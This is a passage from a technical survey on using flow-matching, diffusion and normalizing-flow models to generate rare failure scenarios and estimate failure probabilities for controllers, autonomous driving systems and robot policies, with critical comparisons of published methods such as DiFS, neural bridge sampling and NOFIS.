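Flow matching replaces the many random steps with a smooth path. Take a noise vector z and a recording x, choose a time t between 0 and 1, and mark the point at that time on the straight line between them:

xₜ = (1 − t) · z + t · x.

A point moving along this line has velocity x − z. Training fits a network v_θ(xₜ, t) to these velocities by minimising the average of ‖(x − z) − v_θ(xₜ, t)‖².

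Lines from different pairs can cross. The line from z = −1 to x = 3 and the line from z = 1 to x = −3 both pass through 0 at t = 0.25, the first with velocity 4 and the second with velocity −4. The network can output only one velocity for that place and time, so it learns the average over all the pairs that pass through. The average moves as much probability through each point as the separate lines do, so following it from t = 0 to t = 1 turns the noise distribution into the data distribution. A sampler does this in small steps, adding v_θ(xₜ, t) · Δt each time.

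Training needs only samples from the two ends of the path, so the starting distribution doesn't have to be Gaussian noise. A tester could start from ordinary traffic and end at dangerous traffic.

### Densities from a differential equation

Following the velocity field amounts to solving the differential equation dx/dt = v_θ(x, t), which also gives a density. As a point moves, its log-density falls at the rate at which the field spreads nearby points apart, called the divergence of the field. If a sample x started at z, then

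log p_θ(x) = log p_z(z) − ∫₀¹ div v_θ(xₜ, t) dt.

In one dimension, for instance, the velocity field v(x) = x · ln 3 carries every z to 3z. Its divergence is ln 3 everywhere, so the density falls to a third of its initial value, matching the change-of-variables result for the flow T(z) = 3z.

Diffusion models have a differential equation of the same kind. If the denoiser is exact, replacing the random denoising steps with this equation leaves the distribution of samples unchanged. A tester can therefore get approximate likelihoods from either type of model. They are only approximate because the solver takes steps of finite size and, for situations described by many numbers, testers usually estimate the divergence from random directions because computing it exactly takes too long. Small errors also add up. In a situation described by 1,200 numbers, an error of 0.01 nats per number, always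 in the same direction, totals 12 nats and changes an importance weight by a factor of about 160,000. Delecki and colleagues list the potential to compute likelihoods among their reasons for choosing diffusion, but they don't compute any.

Diffusion models belong with the variational models because of their training objective. Flow matching trains by regression, which fits none of the three families, but it produces a continuous-time normalizing flow, which has a density like other flows. Neither method uses a discriminator, and every recording contributes its own error to the loss, so a model can't achieve a low loss by repeating one realistic sample.

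### Slow samples and sparse regions

A VAE or a GAN generates a situation in one pass through a network, whereas a diffusion or flow-matching model needs one or two passes for every step, and 50 steps is typical for video. The difference matters when a method discards most of its samples. Uesato and colleagues' search used about 330,000 candidates to find one humanoid failure. Generating that many at 50 passes each would take more than 16 million passes.

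Rare situations also contribute few training examples, so the network is least accurate near them. The Gaussian starting noise may itself make extremes hard to reach. The length of a Gaussian vector with 1,200 coordinates is nearly always within 2 or 3 of 34.6, so generation almost never starts from an unusually distant point. Pandey and colleagues suggest that this is why standard diffusion models miss the tails of heavy-tailed data. Jaini and colleagues' theorem about flows also gives reason to expect this, because the map from noise to samples has a slope of at most e^L if the slope of the velocity field never exceeds L.

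Pandey and colleagues replace the Gaussian noise with noise from a Student's t-distribution. During training, the network sees

x₀ + σ · ε/√κ,

where σ is the noise level, ε is Gaussian, and κ is a random positive number with an average of 1. When κ happens to be small, the noise is very large. The degrees of freedom ν control how often this happens. One κ scales the whole noise vector, so the coordinates tend to become extreme together, unlike in Hickling and Prangle's tail layer, which works on each coordinate separately. The loss is still a squared error, and the change to existing code can be as small as two lines. The theory changes more. The KL divergence between two t-distributions has no closed form, so Pandey and colleagues use a different divergence, and the resulting objective isn't a lower bound on the log-likelihood. It approaches the usual bound as ν grows.

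Tests of the method used records from a high-resolution American weather model. The table shows results for predicting the next hour of two quantities. Tail error is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of generated and real values in the tails. Lower values are better in every row.

| Pandey and colleagues | Gaussian noise | ν = 5 | ν = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liquid water in the air column: tail error | 0.715 | 0.665 | 0.419 |
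| Liquid water: root mean squared error | 4.473 | 4.361 | 4.526 |
| Vertical wind: tail error | 0.345 | 0.323 | 0.111 |
| Vertical wind: root mean squared error | 0.664 | 0.674 | 0.734 |

The heaviest noise reproduced the tails best but had the worst average error. The user has to choose ν, and the choice can greatly affect the tail error. When the model generated liquid-water fields from scratch, the tail error on test data was 0.114 with ν = 3 and 0.888 with ν = 5. The best value differed between quantities. The comparisons for fields generated from scratch cover one quantity at a time, so they don't show whether joint extremes occur at the right rate.

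*Heavy-Tailed Flow Matching via Random Clocks* (2026) points out that the t-distribution models work only for ν above 2, where the variance is finite. This excludes the very heavy tails for which Hickling and Prangle saw the largest gains. The paper proposes randomising the "clock" of the flow, which can produce several kinds of heavy tail. *Self-Regulating Annealing in Heavy-Tailed Diffusion Models* (Wakatsuki and Shimazaki, 2026) adds a random sampler to Pandey and colleagues' models and finds that the sampler's noise level must depend on the current sample to reproduce a heavy-tailed distribution.

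### Lowering the failure threshold in stages

Delecki and colleagues' method, Diffusion-based Failure Sampling (DiFS), handles the shortage of failures by training on near misses first. It needs a robustness score for each run, such as the lander's distance from the edge of the pad at touchdown. A run counts as a failure if its score is at or below a threshold, r_fail. The diffusion model takes a desired score as an extra input.

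1. Draw 10,000 situations from p(x), simulate them and record their scores. Train the model on these pairs of situation and score.
2. Set a threshold at the score that separates the worst half of the runs from the rest (the worst 30% for the F-16), but never below r_fail.
3. Pick 10,000 desired scores at random between r_fail and the threshold, and generate a situation for each.
4. Simulate these situations, add them to the data with the scores they actually achieved, and compute a new threshold from this batch in the same way.
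5. Train the model further on all runs that scored below the previous threshold. Return to step 3 until the threshold reaches r_fail.

Taking the score as an extra input lets the model generate cases beyond the failures in its training data. If each batch only reproduced the operating distribution below the current threshold, and each round halved the remaining probability, the lander problem would need 21 rounds to reach its failure probability of 5.6 × 10⁻⁷. The budget of 100,000 simulations allows only ten batches. On a two-dimensional toy problem, the method needed 4 rounds on average with the score as input and 8 without it, and coverage was slightly higher with the score (0.839 against 0.796).

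Aiming beyond the data has a drawback because p(x) no longer enters the algorithm after the first batch. The simulator checks whether a generated situation causes a failure, but nothing checks whether the model produces likely failures more often than unlikely ones. If the model extrapolates too readily towards one kind of failure, those situations enter the training data and can reinforce the error. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether DiFS samples from the failure distribution.

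Delecki and colleagues compared DiFS with adaptive stress testing and the cross-entropy method, giving every method the same number of simulations. The cross-entropy method repeatedly refits a simple distribution, here a mixture of two Gaussians, to move it towards the failures. The table gives the average and spread over five training runs. The failure rate is the share of 1,000 samples that make the controller fail. Coverage is again the k-nearest-neighbour metric, here measured against 1,000 real failures.

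| Delecki and colleagues | Failure rate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| F-16: DiFS | 0.687 ± 0.035 | 0.981 ± 0.005 |
| F-16: cross-entropy method | 0.424 ± 0.411 | 0.341 ± 0.359 |
| F-16: adaptive stress testing | 0.410 ± 0.489 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Lander: DiFS | 0.667 ± 0.071 | 0.876 ± 0.043 |
| Lander: cross-entropy method | 0 | no failures |
| Lander: adaptive stress testing | 0.912 ± 0.065 | 0.031 ± 0.016 |

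On the lander, adaptive stress testing made the controller fail more often than DiFS did, but the failures it found resembled only about 3% of the real ones. Failure rate alone would therefore favor adaptive stress testing, even though it found almost nothing new after its first failure. On the F-16, DiFS was far more consistent than the two older methods, whose spreads are as large as their averages. A failure rate of 0.410 ± 0.489 is what one would expect if two of five runs produced failures nearly always and the other three almost never.

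DiFS finds failures with far fewer simulations than random sampling. On the lander, 100,000 random runs would produce an expected 0.06 failures. DiFS used the same number of simulations for training, and about two thirds of its samples then failed. On the F-16, DiFS took 7.6 hours, compared with 0.7 for the cross-entropy method and 12.9 for adaptive stress testing.

The samples also showed what was going wrong. Delecki and colleagues looked for the directions in which the generated disturbances varied most, and found that the lander's disturbances fell into two groups. Each group appeared to be a constant error in the observed position and orientation, which made the lander drift to one side. They found separate groups only for the pendulum and the lander. Because the F-16 problem had no clear division into failure modes, the lander's coverage of 0.876 is a better guide to how well DiFS covers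 several modes than the near-perfect coverage on the F-16.

These controllers were all designed by hand. DiFS only needs to run the controller, so it could also test a learned policy, but a neural network's failures may be more scattered than those of a simple control rule.

### Collisions at an intersection

DiFS assumes that every run starts from the same state. *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems*, a June 2025 study that shares several authors with DiFS, gives the diffusion model the starting positions and speeds as a further input. In its simulations, a car with a fixed driving rule approaches a four-way intersection while an intruder car arrives from one of the four roads. The model generates errors in the first car's measurements of the intruder's position and speed over 23 time steps. The researchers chose a sensor noise level that would produce a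 reasonable number of failures, so the failure rates don't describe a real car.

Each road the intruder could come from had its own trained model, and these models were compared with the cross-entropy method. Up to 707 million random simulations per road provided real failures for comparison.

| Intruder's road | Random failures | Failure rate: diffusion | Failure rate: cross-entropy | Coverage: diffusion | Coverage: cross-entropy |
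|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South | 1 in 690,000 | 21.3% | 0% | 0.80 | no failures |
| North | 1 in 1,300 | 0.5% | 1.3% | 0.90 | 0.48 |
| West | 1 in 46,000 | 0.9% | 0.7% | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| East | 1 in 11,000 | 1.6% | 1.4% | 0.78 | 0.38 |

For the south road, the diffusion model produced failures about 147,000 times more often than random sampling. For the north road, it produced them only about six times more often after 90 hours of training, so collecting 1,000 failures would still take about 200,000 simulations, compared with 1.3 million with random sampling.

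Part of the reason may be that the sensor errors don't fully determine the outcome. The intruder's behaviour and both cars' destinations are random, so the same errors can lead to a crash in one run and not in another, and no generator of sensor errors can cause a crash every time. The paper instead attributes the result to a trade-off between failure rate and variety, since a model that covers many kinds of failure will also generate some errors that often don't cause one.

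The diffusion samples had a coverage of 0.43 for the west road, so more than half of the real failures there had no generated failure nearby, although the study concludes that coverage was high in all the scenarios. The south-road model also missed some rare cases, which the researchers attribute to abnormal steering after the collision.

### From ordinary traffic to near misses

*Conditional Flow-VAE for Safety-Critical Traffic Scenario Generation* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses flow matching to turn ordinary traffic into dangerous scenes. The method first trains a VAE on both ordinary and dangerous traffic, with a latent vector for each vehicle. It then freezes the VAE and trains a velocity field on the dangerous scenes alone. For each of these scenes, the path starts at a latent vector that the prior produces from the map and the vehicles' past motion, and ends at the encoder's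 latent vector for what actually happened. To make a new scene dangerous, the method draws latents from the prior, moves them along the field and decodes them. Stopping partway gives a milder scene.

Gong and colleagues found only about 500 dangerous scenes in real driving logs and held out 20%, about 100, for testing. Their data consisted of about 10,000 recorded scenes and 10,000 simulated dangerous ones, in which a vehicle cuts in or brakes hard according to simple rules. A near miss is a scene in which the time to collision with the vehicle ahead falls below 3 seconds. The collision rate is the average share of vehicles in a scene that collide.

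| Gong and colleagues | Near misses | Collision rate | Average displacement from the recording |
|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 22.9% | 0.7% | 5.71 |
| VAE trained on dangerous scenes only | 31.2% | 0.8% | 7.32 |
| STRIVE | 30.2% | 7.0% | 7.22 |
| Flow-VAE | 45.8% | 1.6% | 6.51 |

Flow-VAE doubled the plain VAE's near-miss rate with a small increase in collisions. Its lead over STRIVE is less certain. If each of roughly 100 test scenes counts once, sampling error alone gives 95% intervals of about 36% to 56% for Flow-VAE and 21% to 39% for STRIVE. The comparison also favours Flow-VAE because Gong and colleagues treat collisions as unrealistic, since the recorded scenes contain none, whereas STRIVE is designed to find them.

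The near-miss rates also seem inconsistent with the median minimum times to collision that Gong and colleagues report, which are 2.2 seconds for Flow-VAE and 2.9 for the plain VAE. A median below 3 seconds means that at least half of the scenes fell below the near-miss threshold, yet both near-miss rates are under 50%. Excluding collision scenes from the near-miss count might explain the difference, but the paper's definition of the rate includes no such rule.

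The simulated scenes helped despite their simple behaviour. In a separate comparison of training mixtures, the near-miss rate was 35.4% when the velocity field trained only on real dangerous scenes, 39.5% with only simulated ones, and 58.3% with a mixture that was 40% or 60% real. Users can also set the level of danger with a label, and the near-miss rate rose from 28.1% with the mildest label to 50.0% with the strongest.

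The experiments don't test a driving system. The generated near misses are candidate test cases, with no importance weights or estimates of how often each would arise on the road.

### World models as test environments

The generators above produce disturbances or vehicle paths for a conventional simulator, whereas a video world model replaces the simulator. It takes recent camera images and the controller's next actions and generates the images that follow. The controller reacts to these images, and the loop repeats.

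Companies present these models as a source of rare situations. Waymo (2026) built its world model on Genie 3, which was trained on a very large and varied set of videos, and says the model can create scenes its cars have never encountered. NVIDIA says its driving simulator, OmniDreams, expands coverage of rare events. For robots, *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) reports that a video model can predict which policies perform better, including in unfamiliar conditions, and can expose unsafe behaviour.

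Predicting which policy is better is easier than predicting how often each one fails. *Robotic Video World Models* (2026), a survey, describes the usual test as checking whether policies that succeed more often in reality also succeed more often in the generated video. The success rates don't always match. Test sets can be too small to measure rare failures. *Xiaomi Auto World Model 2.0* (2026) evaluates driving policies on 1,000 selected scenes. A policy that passed 1,000 scenes drawn at random from the operating distribution could still fail in up to 0.3% of cases, and this bound doesn't apply to selected scenes.

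A further problem is that driving logs contain few bad outcomes, because human drivers and safety operators prevent most conflicts from becoming crashes. *Breaking survivorship bias in driving world models* (2026) therefore trains on videos of real accidents alongside routine driving. This should help a model show how a crash unfolds. It also makes accidents more common in training than on the road, so a tester would need to correct the model's crash rate before using it to estimate the real one.

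Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *StressDream*, measured how much the training data matter. Their method searches for failures by adjusting the noise from which a diffusion model generates video. A second model estimates whether the video shows a described event, such as a collision, and the gradient of that estimate shows how to change the noise. For the driving model, the search space has 921,600 dimensions. Penalties keep the noise statistically similar to ordinary Gaussian noise, because other noise tends to produce implausible video.

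Seo and colleagues first tested the method on a simulated car whose steering command reverses at random, where they could calculate which action sequences might end in a crash. The search found possible crashes that random samples missed, but without the penalties it also produced crashes that could not happen. For robot manipulation, they recorded 100 failed attempts and generated video from the same starting images and actions. Steering the video model raised the share of these failures that it reproduced from 54% to 94%. Steering could not produce collisions from a driving model that had not been trained on them, and random samples from a version trained on collisions matched the description better. Seo and colleagues warn that an outcome can be plausible under the model but physically impossible.

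This search shows whether a failure can happen in the model, but does not estimate its probability. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) made the closest check of failure frequencies by running the same robot policies in seven world models and a conventional simulator. They tested five policies on 20 two-armed manipulation tasks, with 50 runs of each policy on each task, and sorted failures into poor plans, such as reaching for the wrong object, and poor execution, such as dropping the right one. On average, the frequency of each failure type in the world models differed from that in the conventional simulator by 15.9 to 33.5 percentage points. Repeating the runs in the conventional simulator gave a difference of 6.1 points, so chance can explain about that much of the gap.

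The models also predicted failures at the wrong stage of a task. In one block-sorting task, a policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66% of the simulator's runs and while placing it in 16%. One world model predicted 6% and 46%, so an engineer relying on it would have worked on placing instead of grasping.

Zhang and colleagues then looked for small changes in a scene that sharply reduced a policy's success, and tested 60 such changes in each of the seven world models. In 400 of the 420 comparisons, the world model understated the effect. Turning a bottle from 60 to 80 degrees, for example, cut one policy's success rate from 100% to 0% in the simulator. Two world models showed a drop of 20 percentage points, one showed no change and four showed an improvement. A tester using these models would tend to miss the conditions in which a policy stops working.

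All of these failures are common. With 50 runs per task and policy, a failure that happens once in a hundred runs has a 61% chance of never appearing. We know of no published comparison of a world model's frequencies with real ones for events much rarer than one in a hundred. Plain sampling could hardly provide one now, because video models take several minutes per sample. At three minutes per sample, a single machine would need about 17 years to generate the three million samples required for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-million event.

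## Steering samples towards failures and estimating how often they occur

A generator that imitates ordinary operation produces failures no more often than they occur in operation, so a tester has to steer its samples towards failure. The steering method determines what the generator must supply (samples, gradients or a density) and whether the tester can also estimate a failure rate from the results.

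A small problem shows the differences. A situation consists of two independent standard Gaussian numbers, x₀ and x₁, and the system fails when |x₀| and x₁ both reach 3. The failures lie in two corners of the plane, one beyond (3, 3) and the other beyond (−3, 3). A standard Gaussian exceeds 3 with probability 0.00135, so each corner has probability 0.00135² ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ and the failure probability is about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶. (Delecki and colleagues also use this problem, but their table gives 3.5 × 10⁻⁵, about ten times too high.)

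### Four ways to reach the failures

Filtering with a failure predictor, as Uesato and colleagues did, requires only samples from the generator, but it requires many of them. In the two-corner problem, even a perfect filter has to examine about 274,000 samples for each failure it finds.

Conditioning gives the model an extra input that describes the outcome. To generate failures, we set this input to a value that indicates failure. Diffusion-based Failure Sampling uses a robustness score as the input. The model needs training examples with known outcomes, including failures or near misses.

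Latent search adjusts a latent vector until the decoded situation makes the system fail, as STRIVE does with traffic. Gradients make the search much faster, but the failures it finds don't show how common each kind is. Sinha, O'Kelly and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Bridge Sampling for Evaluating Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems*, point out that in the two-corner problem gradient descent pushes every sample onto the lines x₁ = |x₀|. The distance to failure depends only on the smaller of |x₀| and x₁, so descent increases the smaller one until the two are equal. Real failures are spread over both corners, and correcting the distortion would require second derivatives, which don't exist on those lines.

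Adaptive methods, such as the cross-entropy method, refit the proposal distribution to the most dangerous runs so far and repeat with a stricter threshold.

| Method | Needed to find failures | Also needed to estimate the failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Samples and a failure predictor | The probability of keeping each sample |
| Conditioning | Training examples with known outcomes | Densities of the operating distribution and the conditional model |
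| Latent search | A decoder, preferably with gradients | Latent vectors drawn from a known distribution |
| Adaptive proposal | Samples from the proposal and their scores | Densities of the operating distribution and the proposal |

### A small error around a wrong answer

Suppose a tester has found the right-hand corner and uses a unit-variance Gaussian centred on (3, 3) as the proposal. A quarter of the draws fail. Each failure has an importance weight of exp(9 − 3x₀ − 3x₁), which is about 0.00012 at the corner and smaller beyond it. With 10,000 draws, the tester will almost certainly report a failure probability of about 1.8 × 10⁻⁶, half the true value, with a standard error of about 4%.

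The estimate is unbiased because the proposal has positive density everywhere. But only about one draw in two billion lands in the left-hand corner. Such a draw would have a weight of about 3,700 on average, which would raise the estimate to about 0.37, a hundred thousand times too high. The estimate is correct on average over all possible runs only because these rare overestimates balance the usual underestimates. The tester can't detect this problem from the standard error, which depends only on the weights in the sample. The estimator's true variance is nearly 9,000 times that of plain random testing.

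Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a one-dimensional version of this result. Their system fails when a Gaussian input is at least γ or at most −kγ, with k between 0 and 3, and the proposal is centred on γ. As γ grows, the true relative error grows exponentially. Unless the number of samples grows just as fast, the estimate settles at the probability of the upper failures alone, while the error estimated from the sample stays small enough to look acceptable. If k is less than 1, the missed failures are more likely than the upper ones. With γ = 4 and k = 0.75, for example, the tester would report a failure probability of 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ when the true value is 1.4 × 10⁻³, more than forty times higher.

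In the two-corner problem, drawing half the samples around each corner solves this. If the weights use the density of the whole mixture, 10,000 draws give an estimate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, again with an error of about 4%. Arief and colleagues call the most likely failure in each such region a "dominating point". They prove that a mixture of Gaussians needs relatively few samples, even for extremely rare failures, but the proof requires a Gaussian centred on every dominating point.

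A common precaution is to draw some of the samples from p(x). If a tenth of them come from p(x), no weight can exceed 10, which limits the variance. This does little to help find the other corner, though, because among 10,000 draws, the 1,000 from p(x) have only about a 0.2% chance of reaching it.

### Does a failure rate require an exact density?

The importance weight p(x)/q(x) contains two densities, so it may seem that only models with an exact density, such as flows and Gaussian mixtures, can estimate failure rates. But a tester can put the weights on the latent vectors instead. Let G be a generator that turns a latent vector z, with known density p(z), into a situation G(z). The tester draws z₁, …, zₙ from another known distribution q(z), runs the system on each G(zᵢ), and computes

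(1/n) · Σ cᵢ · p(zᵢ)/q(zᵢ),

where cᵢ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Both densities are usually simple Gaussians, so the weights are exact.

This works even for a GAN, because the formula doesn't use the density of G(z). The generator doesn't have to be invertible either, because if several latent vectors produce the same situation, each contributes its share of the probability. In a VAE, the decoder's noise has the same distribution under both p and q, so it cancels out of the weight. In a diffusion model, z is the starting noise plus any noise added in later steps. In a flow, the stretching factor cancels, so p(z)/q(z) equals the ratio of the corresponding densities of x.

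The result is the failure rate under the generator's distribution, not the real-world rate. If a GAN generates the only situation in which the controller fails a thousand times too rarely, the estimate will be a thousand times too low, however many samples the tester draws. A flow with the same error will give the same estimate, even though it computes densities exactly.

The generator's density does matter when the tester knows p(x) independently, for example from a sensor's noise specification, and uses the generator as a proposal. Each sample's weight is then p(x)/q(x), where q(x) is the density of the generated situations. This weight corrects for the generator's errors as long as the generator can produce every situation that causes a failure. A flow provides q(x) exactly and a diffusion model approximately, but a GAN doesn't provide it.

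Latent weights also become unreliable in very large latent spaces. The driving model in the StressDream study by Seo and colleagues starts from 921,600 noise values. Shifting the mean of every value by 0.01 gives the log weight a standard deviation of 9.6, and an increase of one standard deviation multiplies the weight by about 15,000. Unless the shift closely follows the direction of the failures, a few samples will dominate the estimate. Weighting is much easier for a VAE with ten latent coordinates.

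### Neural bridge sampling

Four published methods show how well these ideas work in practice, but only Sinha and colleagues' neural bridge sampling has published tests on learned controllers.

Neural bridge sampling moves a population of situations from p(x) towards failure in stages and measures how much the probability falls at each stage. Let f(x) be a safety score, with failure when f(x) is at most γ. The population at stage k follows a distribution proportional to

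ρₖ(x) = p(x) · exp(−βₖ · max(f(x) − γ, 0)).

At the start β₀ = 0, so ρ₀ is simply p(x). As β increases, safe situations lose probability, especially those far from failure, while failing situations keep their original density. Write Zₖ for the integral of ρₖ. It starts at 1 and approaches P(fail) as β grows. The procedure is as follows:

1. Draw situations from p(x) and simulate them.
2. Increase β as far as possible without letting the estimated ratio Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ fall below a chosen fraction.
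3. Resample the population to favour situations close to failure. Then move each one using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a random search that uses gradients of log p(x) and f(x).
4. Train a normalizing flow to map the new population to a standard Gaussian, and use the flows from this stage and the previous one to estimate Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a chosen share of the population fails. Multiply all the ratios together, and multiply the result by that share.

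Without the flow, the estimate in step 4 would be

Zₖ₊₁/Zₖ ≈ [average of √(ρₖ₊₁/ρₖ) over population k] / [average of √(ρₖ/ρₖ₊₁) over population k+1].

The first average estimates the integral of √(ρₖρₖ₊₁) divided by Zₖ, and the second estimates the same integral divided by Zₖ₊₁, so the integral cancels in their ratio. The estimate is accurate when the two populations overlap. The flow increases the overlap by mapping both to nearly the same Gaussian, and also makes step 3 more effective. The flow doesn't have to model the operating distribution p(x), because the method assumes that p(x) is known.

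The table shows typical relative errors over ten trials, calculated as the square root of the mean squared errors that Sinha and colleagues report. For each problem, all methods had the same budget, between 50,000 and 100,000 simulator queries. Splitting also moves a population through increasingly strict thresholds, but without gradients or a flow.

| Sinha and colleagues | Learned controller | Failure probability | Random | Splitting | Bridge, no flow | Bridge with flow |
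|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two corners | No | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ | 109% | 13% | 23% | 7% |
| MountainCar | Yes | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 49% | 74% | 62% | 31% |
| Rocket 1 | No | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 105% | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| Rocket 2 | No | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 29% | 12% | 18% | 9% |
| AttentionAgentRacer | Yes | about 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 104% | 101% | 95% | 48% |
| WorldModelRacer | Yes | about 9.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 98% | 90% | 89% | 35% |

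An error of 7% on the two-corner problem means the method found both corners. Splitting did too, probably because both methods start with a population spread over both sides. The flow helped most with the learned controllers. On MountainCar, where a car has to climb a hill, the failures form a very irregular region, and splitting and the bridge without a flow both did worse than random testing.

The MountainCar controller is a neural network that other researchers had formally verified. They proved that it earns a high reward from every starting position in a given range if the car starts at rest. When Sinha and colleagues gave the car a small random initial velocity, with a standard deviation of 0.01, the controller failed about 16 times in a million.

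The last two rows show results for controllers that drive a simulated racing car using camera images. Their average rewards are almost the same (903 and 899), but the first is about 2.6 times more likely to fail, which means earning a reward of 150 or less. Each situation consists of 24 numbers that determine the track. The simulator doesn't supply gradients, so Sinha and colleagues fitted a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the safety score and used the model's gradients instead.

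The racing results are weaker evidence than the others. Each simulation took up to a minute, so the reference failure rates come from only two million random runs, which produced about 50 failures for one controller and 19 for the other. Because these rates are uncertain, the errors in the table measure only the variation between repeated estimates. As the two-corner problem shows, a method can give very consistent estimates even when it misses a failure mode.

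Sinha and colleagues prove that their method's advantage over random testing grows as failures become rarer. The proof assumes a large population that step 3 mixes thoroughly, which may not hold if the random search can't move between failure modes.

### NOFIS: adding layers to a flow

Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Rare Event Probability Learning by Normalizing Flows*, use the flow itself as the proposal. Their method, NOFIS, needs a score g(x) that is zero or below for a failure. The tester chooses a series of decreasing thresholds a₁, a₂, …, a_M, ending at zero. At stage m, the flow learns to approximate a distribution proportional to

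p(x) · exp(−τ · max(g(x) − aₘ, 0)).

This resembles the formula in neural bridge sampling, except that the sharpness τ stays fixed while the threshold moves. The flow starts from p(x). Each stage adds eight new layers and trains only those, so the flow only has to learn the small change from the previous threshold. The finished flow has an exact density, which gives the importance weights.

As in the method of Dawson and colleagues, the training objective averages over the flow's own samples, so it does not directly penalize missing a failure mode. Gao and colleagues tried the forward divergence instead, but training went badly because they had to estimate it with importance weights. The gradual stages may help the flow keep modes it would otherwise lose. In a test with two circular failure regions on opposite sides of the origin, the flow learned both.

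The table shows some of the ten tests. Errors are in powers of ten, so 0.11 means the estimate is wrong by a factor of about 1.3, and 0.61 means a factor of about 4. Subset simulation, a form of splitting that dates from 2001, uses no generative model. The adaptive mixture is the cross-entropy method with several Gaussians.

| Gao and colleagues: average error | Failure probability | Subset simulation | Adaptive mixture | NOFIS |
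|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two circular regions | 4.7 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| 40-dimensional test function | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.80 | 15.56 | 0.38 |
| Charge-pump circuit | 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.15 | 12.77 | 0.12 |
| Optical splitter | 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.18 | 15.28 | 0.11 |
| Image classifier with noisy weights | 6.0 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.55 | failed | 0.61 |

NOFIS had the smallest error in nine of the ten tests, though its advantage over subset simulation was small in most of them. It used no more simulations than any other method, except on the optical splitter, where a classifier-based method used fewer but had an error of 2.84. The errors above 10 mostly come from runs that found few or no failures, because the calculation replaces an estimate of zero with 10⁻²⁰.

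None of the ten tests involves a controller. The image classifier is a neural network, but the test adds noise to its weights rather than changing its input images. A version published in 2024, *NOFIS*, presents the method as a tool for analysing circuit failures.

NOFIS could be hard to use on a controller for two reasons. Its training loss needs the gradient of g, although Gao and colleagues describe g as a black box and count only how often they evaluate it. The tester must also choose the thresholds by hand so that each stage is about ten times rarer than the last, which is difficult without a rough idea of the failure rate. *Repulsive normalizing flow mixtures for adaptive importance sampling* (2026) lists several other methods that use flows in this way, including REIN, which learns proposals for reliability analysis.

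### Searching the latent space of a trained flow

NOFIS trains a new flow for each definition of failure. Kruse, Tzikas and colleagues (2025), in *Enhanced Importance Sampling Through Latent Space Exploration in Normalizing Flows*, instead train one flow on the states that a simulator produces and then use latent weights to estimate the probability of any set of states that counts as failure:

1. Choose examples of failing states and map them to latent vectors by running the flow backwards.
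2. Fit the smallest ellipsoid that contains the latent vectors of each failure mode.
3. Use the cross-entropy method, or a similar method that moves samples in stages, to find a latent proposal that reaches the ellipsoids. Weight each sample by p(z)/q(z).

A sample counts as a failure if it lies inside an ellipsoid. The search therefore needs no new simulations, but its accuracy depends on how well the ellipsoids and the flow represent the real failures.

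The table compares searching the latent space with searching the original states, using the cross-entropy method in both cases. The errors are averages over repeated trials, shown with their spread, and a negative error means an underestimate. Coverage is the k-nearest-neighbour metric.

| Kruse and colleagues | Failure probability | Error: latent | Error: original | Coverage: latent | Coverage: original |
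|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot | 0.0072 | +48% ± 8% | −54% ± 27% | 0.791 | 0.378 |
| Drifting racing car | 0.0062 | −4% ± 1% | −1% ± 66% | 0.813 | 0.555 |
| F-16 ground avoidance | 0.0043 | −61.5% ± 0.1% | −100% | 0.586 | 0.023 |

The latent search covered more of the real failures in every problem, but better coverage didn't always mean a better estimate. On the robot, the staged method in the original space had a coverage of only 0.565 but an average error of 6%. On the F-16, all 20 latent estimates were almost identical and about 61% too low, so a tester who judged them by their consistency would be misled, as in the two-corner problem. The flow, the ellipsoids or both could be responsible for the low estimates, but the results don't show which.

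These failures are common enough for simpler methods to estimate their rate. The latent search on the F-16 used 300,000 samples. The same number of random simulations would contain about 1,300 failures and estimate the failure rate with an error of about 3%. Training the flow took another million simulations, which would have contained about 4,300 failures. Reusing a trained flow may still be convenient when the definition of failure changes, but these tests don't show that the method can estimate the rate of very rare failures.

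None of the three systems has a learned controller. The robot follows preset commands, the racing car plans its movements by repeated optimisation, and the F-16 uses the hand-designed collision-avoidance system. Kruse and colleagues don't test latent weights on a VAE or a GAN, and we know of no published work that does.

### Bounds that allow for missing failures

Arief and colleagues take a more cautious approach with Deep-PrAE, which estimates an upper bound on the failure probability instead of the probability itself. The method assumes orthogonal monotonicity, meaning that if a situation causes a failure, increasing any of its coordinates still causes a failure. So if a run is safe, every situation with smaller coordinates is also safe. For example, if the system survives a gust of 10 m/s with a sensor error of 2 degrees, it must also survive any smaller gust combined with any smaller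 error.

1. Collect safe and failing runs with any search method, such as cross-entropy.
2. Each safe run marks out a box of situations that must be safe. Treat everything outside these boxes as a possible failure.
3. Train a neural network to separate safe runs from failures. Then adjust its threshold until every situation it classifies as safe lies inside the boxes.
4. Find the dominating points of the region that the network classifies as failing. Estimate the probability of this region with a mixture of Gaussians centred on them.

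The resulting region contains every real failure, so its probability is an upper bound on the failure probability. A similar argument using the failing runs gives a lower bound. Step 4 can find all the dominating points because the network is piecewise linear, so an optimisation solver can search it exactly. Using the boxes directly would also give a valid bound, but their jagged edges create many unnecessary dominating points.

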